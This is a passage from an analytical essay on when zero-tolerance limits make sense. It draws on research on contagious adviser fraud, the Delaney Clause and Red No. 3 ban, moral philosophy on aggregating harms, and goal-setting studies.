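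Zero was the right target for smallpox. Without a vaccine, eliminating the disease would have required intolerable quarantines, but vaccination made zero achievable, and countries could then stop vaccinating. Smallpox is therefore a counterexample to a heading in *Your Book Review*, the blog review of Davies's book, that extends the argument against zero targets to bad things in general. Fraud is different because people can reinvent it as soon as the checks stop, so keeping it at zero would cost money every year.

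### Fraud that spreads

If people copy frauds that succeed, a missed fraud costs more than the sum stolen. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) found good evidence of copying among US financial advisers. Dishonest advisers often choose to work together, so they studied mergers, which give advisers colleagues they did not choose.

Suppose two firms with branches in Atlanta and Boston merge, and only the first firm's Atlanta branch has a record of misconduct. The second firm's Atlanta advisers now work beside people with that record, but its Boston advisers do not. Comparing these two groups rules out explanations based on changes across the whole firm. In such comparisons, advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it.

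In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) estimate that each case leads to an average of 0.59 more. If each of those also leads to 0.59 more, and so on, one case becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, including the original. If the 0.59 already counts the later rounds, the total is about 1.6. In the earlier example of a $90 missed fraud and a $10 false alarm, copying at this rate would lower the cut-off from 10% to between 4.4% and 6.5%.

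Copying may also happen between companies. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2015) found that financial misconduct in a city's dominant industry predicts misconduct at local firms in other industries. They attribute this to social norms rather than weak local enforcement, but this correlation is weaker evidence of copying than the mergers are.

If successful fraud inspired many more imitators, the best policy would be to allow almost none. Suppose 100 people a year try to take $10,000 each from a benefit programme, and each success prompts ten more people to try the following year. Suppose also that each $100,000 spent on checks halves *u*, the share of attempts that succeed. If *u* is below 10%, the number of successes settles at 100*u* ÷ (1 − 10*u*) a year. Otherwise, fraud keeps growing.

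| Spending on checks | Share who succeed | Spending plus fraud, no copying | Spending plus fraud, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25% | $450,000 | Keeps growing |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $425,000 | Keeps growing |
| $400,000 | 6.3% | $463,000 | $567,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.1% | $531,000 | $545,000 |
| $600,000 | 1.6% | $616,000 | $619,000 |

If nobody copies successful frauds, the government should spend $300,000 on checks and let one attempt in eight succeed. That budget would be disastrous if others do copy them, and the best budget in the table then lets only about 3% of attempts succeed. Even then, the government should not aim for zero, because the checks already stop most of the imitators and another $100,000 would prevent only about $27,000 of fraud.

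The merger evidence better supports another form of zero tolerance, in which a firm dismisses every adviser whose misconduct it has proved. This removes the person others might copy, and it does not require the firm to accuse a larger number of honest advisers on weak evidence. However, the study did not test this policy, because it measured who worked with whom, not how firms punished offenders.

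### Harms that cannot be undone

A fraud that bankrupts a company costs it all its future profits as well as the money stolen. Suppose it costs $10,000 to delay a $1 million payment while checking it for fraud. A company that could survive the loss should delay the payment if the chance of fraud is more than about 1%. If the loss would destroy a business worth $20 million, the cut-off falls to 0.05%. Small risks of ruin also add up, since a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year becomes about 40% over 50 years.

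This reasoning supports a limit very close to zero when refusing a case does little harm. A manufacturer that suspects live virus in a batch of polio vaccine, as in Jeffrey's example, can destroy the batch and make another. But a regulator that refuses the only drug for a fatal disease has no replacement, and the deaths of patients who go without it are also irreversible.

### A ban instead of a judgement

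Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, the FDA may not treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in humans or animals, however small the dose people eat. The clause is named after James Delaney, a congressman who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food. The government at first thought the clause unnecessary, because the bill already required additives to be safe, but accepted it shortly before the House debate. Congress added a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

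Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, defends the Delaney clause as a sensible division of labour in which scientists decide whether a substance causes cancer and Congress decides whether the public should bear the risk. In 1960, health secretary Arthur Flemming told Congress that officials had no use for more discretion because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen.

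Turner also gives evidence that officials had used their discretion poorly elsewhere. The FDA surveyed 900 scientists to draw up its first list of ingredients "generally recognised as safe". Only 350 replied, and 194 endorsed the whole list. The agency dismissed some scientists' complaints about the sweetener cyclamate and the flavouring safrole, and later had to act against both.

A ban can beat case-by-case judgement even if most of the banned substances are harmless. Suppose that 100 additives cause cancer in animals but only 20 would harm people, at a cost of $50 million each. Officials who judge each additive separately approve 76 of the 80 harmless ones but, under pressure from manufacturers, also approve six of the harmful ones. Their mistakes cost $300 million plus the value of four harmless additives. A ban costs the value of all 80 harmless additives, so it is better if a harmless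 additive is worth less than about $4 million on average.

Many legislators thought dyes had little value. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) quotes Delaney's remark that colour additives have "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". The case concerned two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals. The FDA had approved them because government scientists estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other.

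The D.C. Circuit agreed that such risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, carries about nine times the risk of the more dangerous dye. The court still ruled, "with some reluctance", that the law allowed no exception. It suggested that Congress had been alarmed about cancer, had thought losing a few dyes would do little harm, and had expected to change the law if necessary. This fits the expected-cost formula, which gives a cut-off close to zero when a false alarm does almost no harm.

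An absolute ban on one danger can also increase another. The court pointed out that, because the clause covers only cancer, a manufacturer might switch from a carcinogenic dye with a one in 20 million risk to a toxic one with a one in 10 million risk. If 100 million people used the product, the expected number harmed would rise from five to ten.

In 1977, the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in animals. The ban looked expensive, so Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Going back to Congress therefore worked, though only for a product with enough political support.

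### Pesticides and Red No. 3

The Delaney Clause applied to carcinogenic pesticide residue in processed food only when the residue exceeded the level the law allowed on the raw crop. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make exceptions above that level, even for trivial risks.

Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the definition of "food additive". The House passed the change 417 to 0. Turner shows that the law left the Delaney Clause unchanged, although many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it. The law required a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional report interpreted as no more than one cancer per million lifetimes. The law also added a tenfold safety margin for children.

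The new standard also covered raw crops, for which regulators had previously weighed the risk of cancer against the pesticide's benefits. A limit slightly above zero that covers all food may protect people better than a zero limit that leaves out much of it. Campaigners disagreed about whether the new standard would, and some supporters of the law disliked that it still made some allowance for a pesticide's benefits.

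In January 2025, the FDA used the 1960 clause to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. The FDA based its order (Federal Register, 2025) on two studies in which male rats developed thyroid tumours after eating large amounts of the dye. It estimated that people consume at most 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times as much, had not produced the hormonal changes linked to the tumours. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, which does not match these two doses.

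The FDA concluded that the dye met its ordinary safety standard but that the law required a ban anyway. The FDA (2025) said that the dye causes cancer in male rats in a way that does not occur in humans, and that the available evidence did not support claims that it puts people at risk.

In *FDA finally bans cancer-causing food dye*, CSPI, the consumer group that led the petition for the ban, argues that the clause had already removed the dye from cosmetics and should apply equally to food. That is a sound reading of the law, but it doesn't show that the dye harms people. According to the FDA, the ban will prevent little or no cancer. The best defence of the ban is that exceptions for well-studied dyes would make it easier for manufacturers to win exceptions for dangerous ones.

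The history of Red No. 3 also weakens the argument that a simple rule removes officials' discretion, because the FDA still controlled when to make the decision the rule required. The agency had concluded by 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats, but it left the food approval in place for another 35 years. It then gave manufacturers until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until 18 January 2028 to remove it from medicines.

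The FDA still uses the clause. In November 2026, it revoked its approval of methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables because the solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals (FDA, 2026).

### Trading one person's harm for another's benefit

Some philosophers object to expected-cost calculations because they add up harms to different people. A patient who dies from a bad drug gains nothing from a stranger's cure. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks while many people watch a football match. Scanlon argues that the station should interrupt the broadcast to free him, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

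This is a strong argument against policies like Michigan's, where false fraud findings ruined some people to save each taxpayer very little. It gives much less support to zero tolerance for wrongful approvals, because a patient who misses a cure can lose as much as one who takes a harmful drug. John Taurek went further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), denying that it is better to save five people than one when each would otherwise die. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. A regulator who agreed with him would have no reason to favour people harmed by approved drugs over people harmed by delays.

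Scanlon also accepts that people may build transmission towers even though some workers will predictably be injured. Similarly, nobody knows in advance exactly whom a drug approval threshold will harm. Someone who doesn't yet know which illnesses they will have could reasonably prefer the threshold that minimises their total risk. This argument is weaker for people who are already ill, because they know which drugs they need.

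Other philosophers think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. In "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967), Philippa Foot considers a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. She argues that he must not, because the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. A state injures an honest claimant by punishing them, whereas it only fails to prevent a crime when it misses a fraud. Foot's distinction therefore counts against zero tolerance for fraud.

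The distinction is harder to apply to drugs. A regulator that refuses a drug forbids a willing company to sell to a willing patient, which is more than failing to help. If approving a harmful drug and refusing a good one are both injuries by the state, a closer comparison is Foot's driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between hitting five people and hitting one. Foot says he should steer towards the one because he should do the least injury he can, which is close to the expected-cost rule.

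Someone who believes a wrongful approval is morally worse than a missed cure can still give it more weight. For the 1,000 candidate drugs, a weight of ten lowers the best α to 0.13%, not to zero.

### Zero as a target and zero as a limit

A government can aim for zero harm without banning everything that carries a risk. In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads, but it did not ban driving. Road deaths fell by more than half over the next 25 years. They also fell steeply in other European countries, so it is unclear how much the goal contributed.

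Campaigners value zero partly because it motivates people. According to Turner, one group that opposed the 1996 pesticide law said "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". Politicians also have a reason to avoid naming any other figure because, as McKenzie implies, none would want to be known as being in favour of benefits fraud.

Targets can also encourage dishonesty. In "Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior" (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked people to make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people told only to do their best, especially if they missed it narrowly. An agency with a target of zero fraud could appear to meet it by counting only convictions, as some Minnesota officials did when asked to estimate childcare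 fraud.

A target does the most good when it leads people to look for better tests. A merchant who aims for zero fraud might buy a more accurate detector while still choosing the cut-off by its costs. But if the merchant pays bonuses only for reducing fraud, the target begins to act as a limit, because staff lose money when they miss fraud but not when they turn away honest customers. The merchant can avoid this by basing bonuses on false alarms as well.
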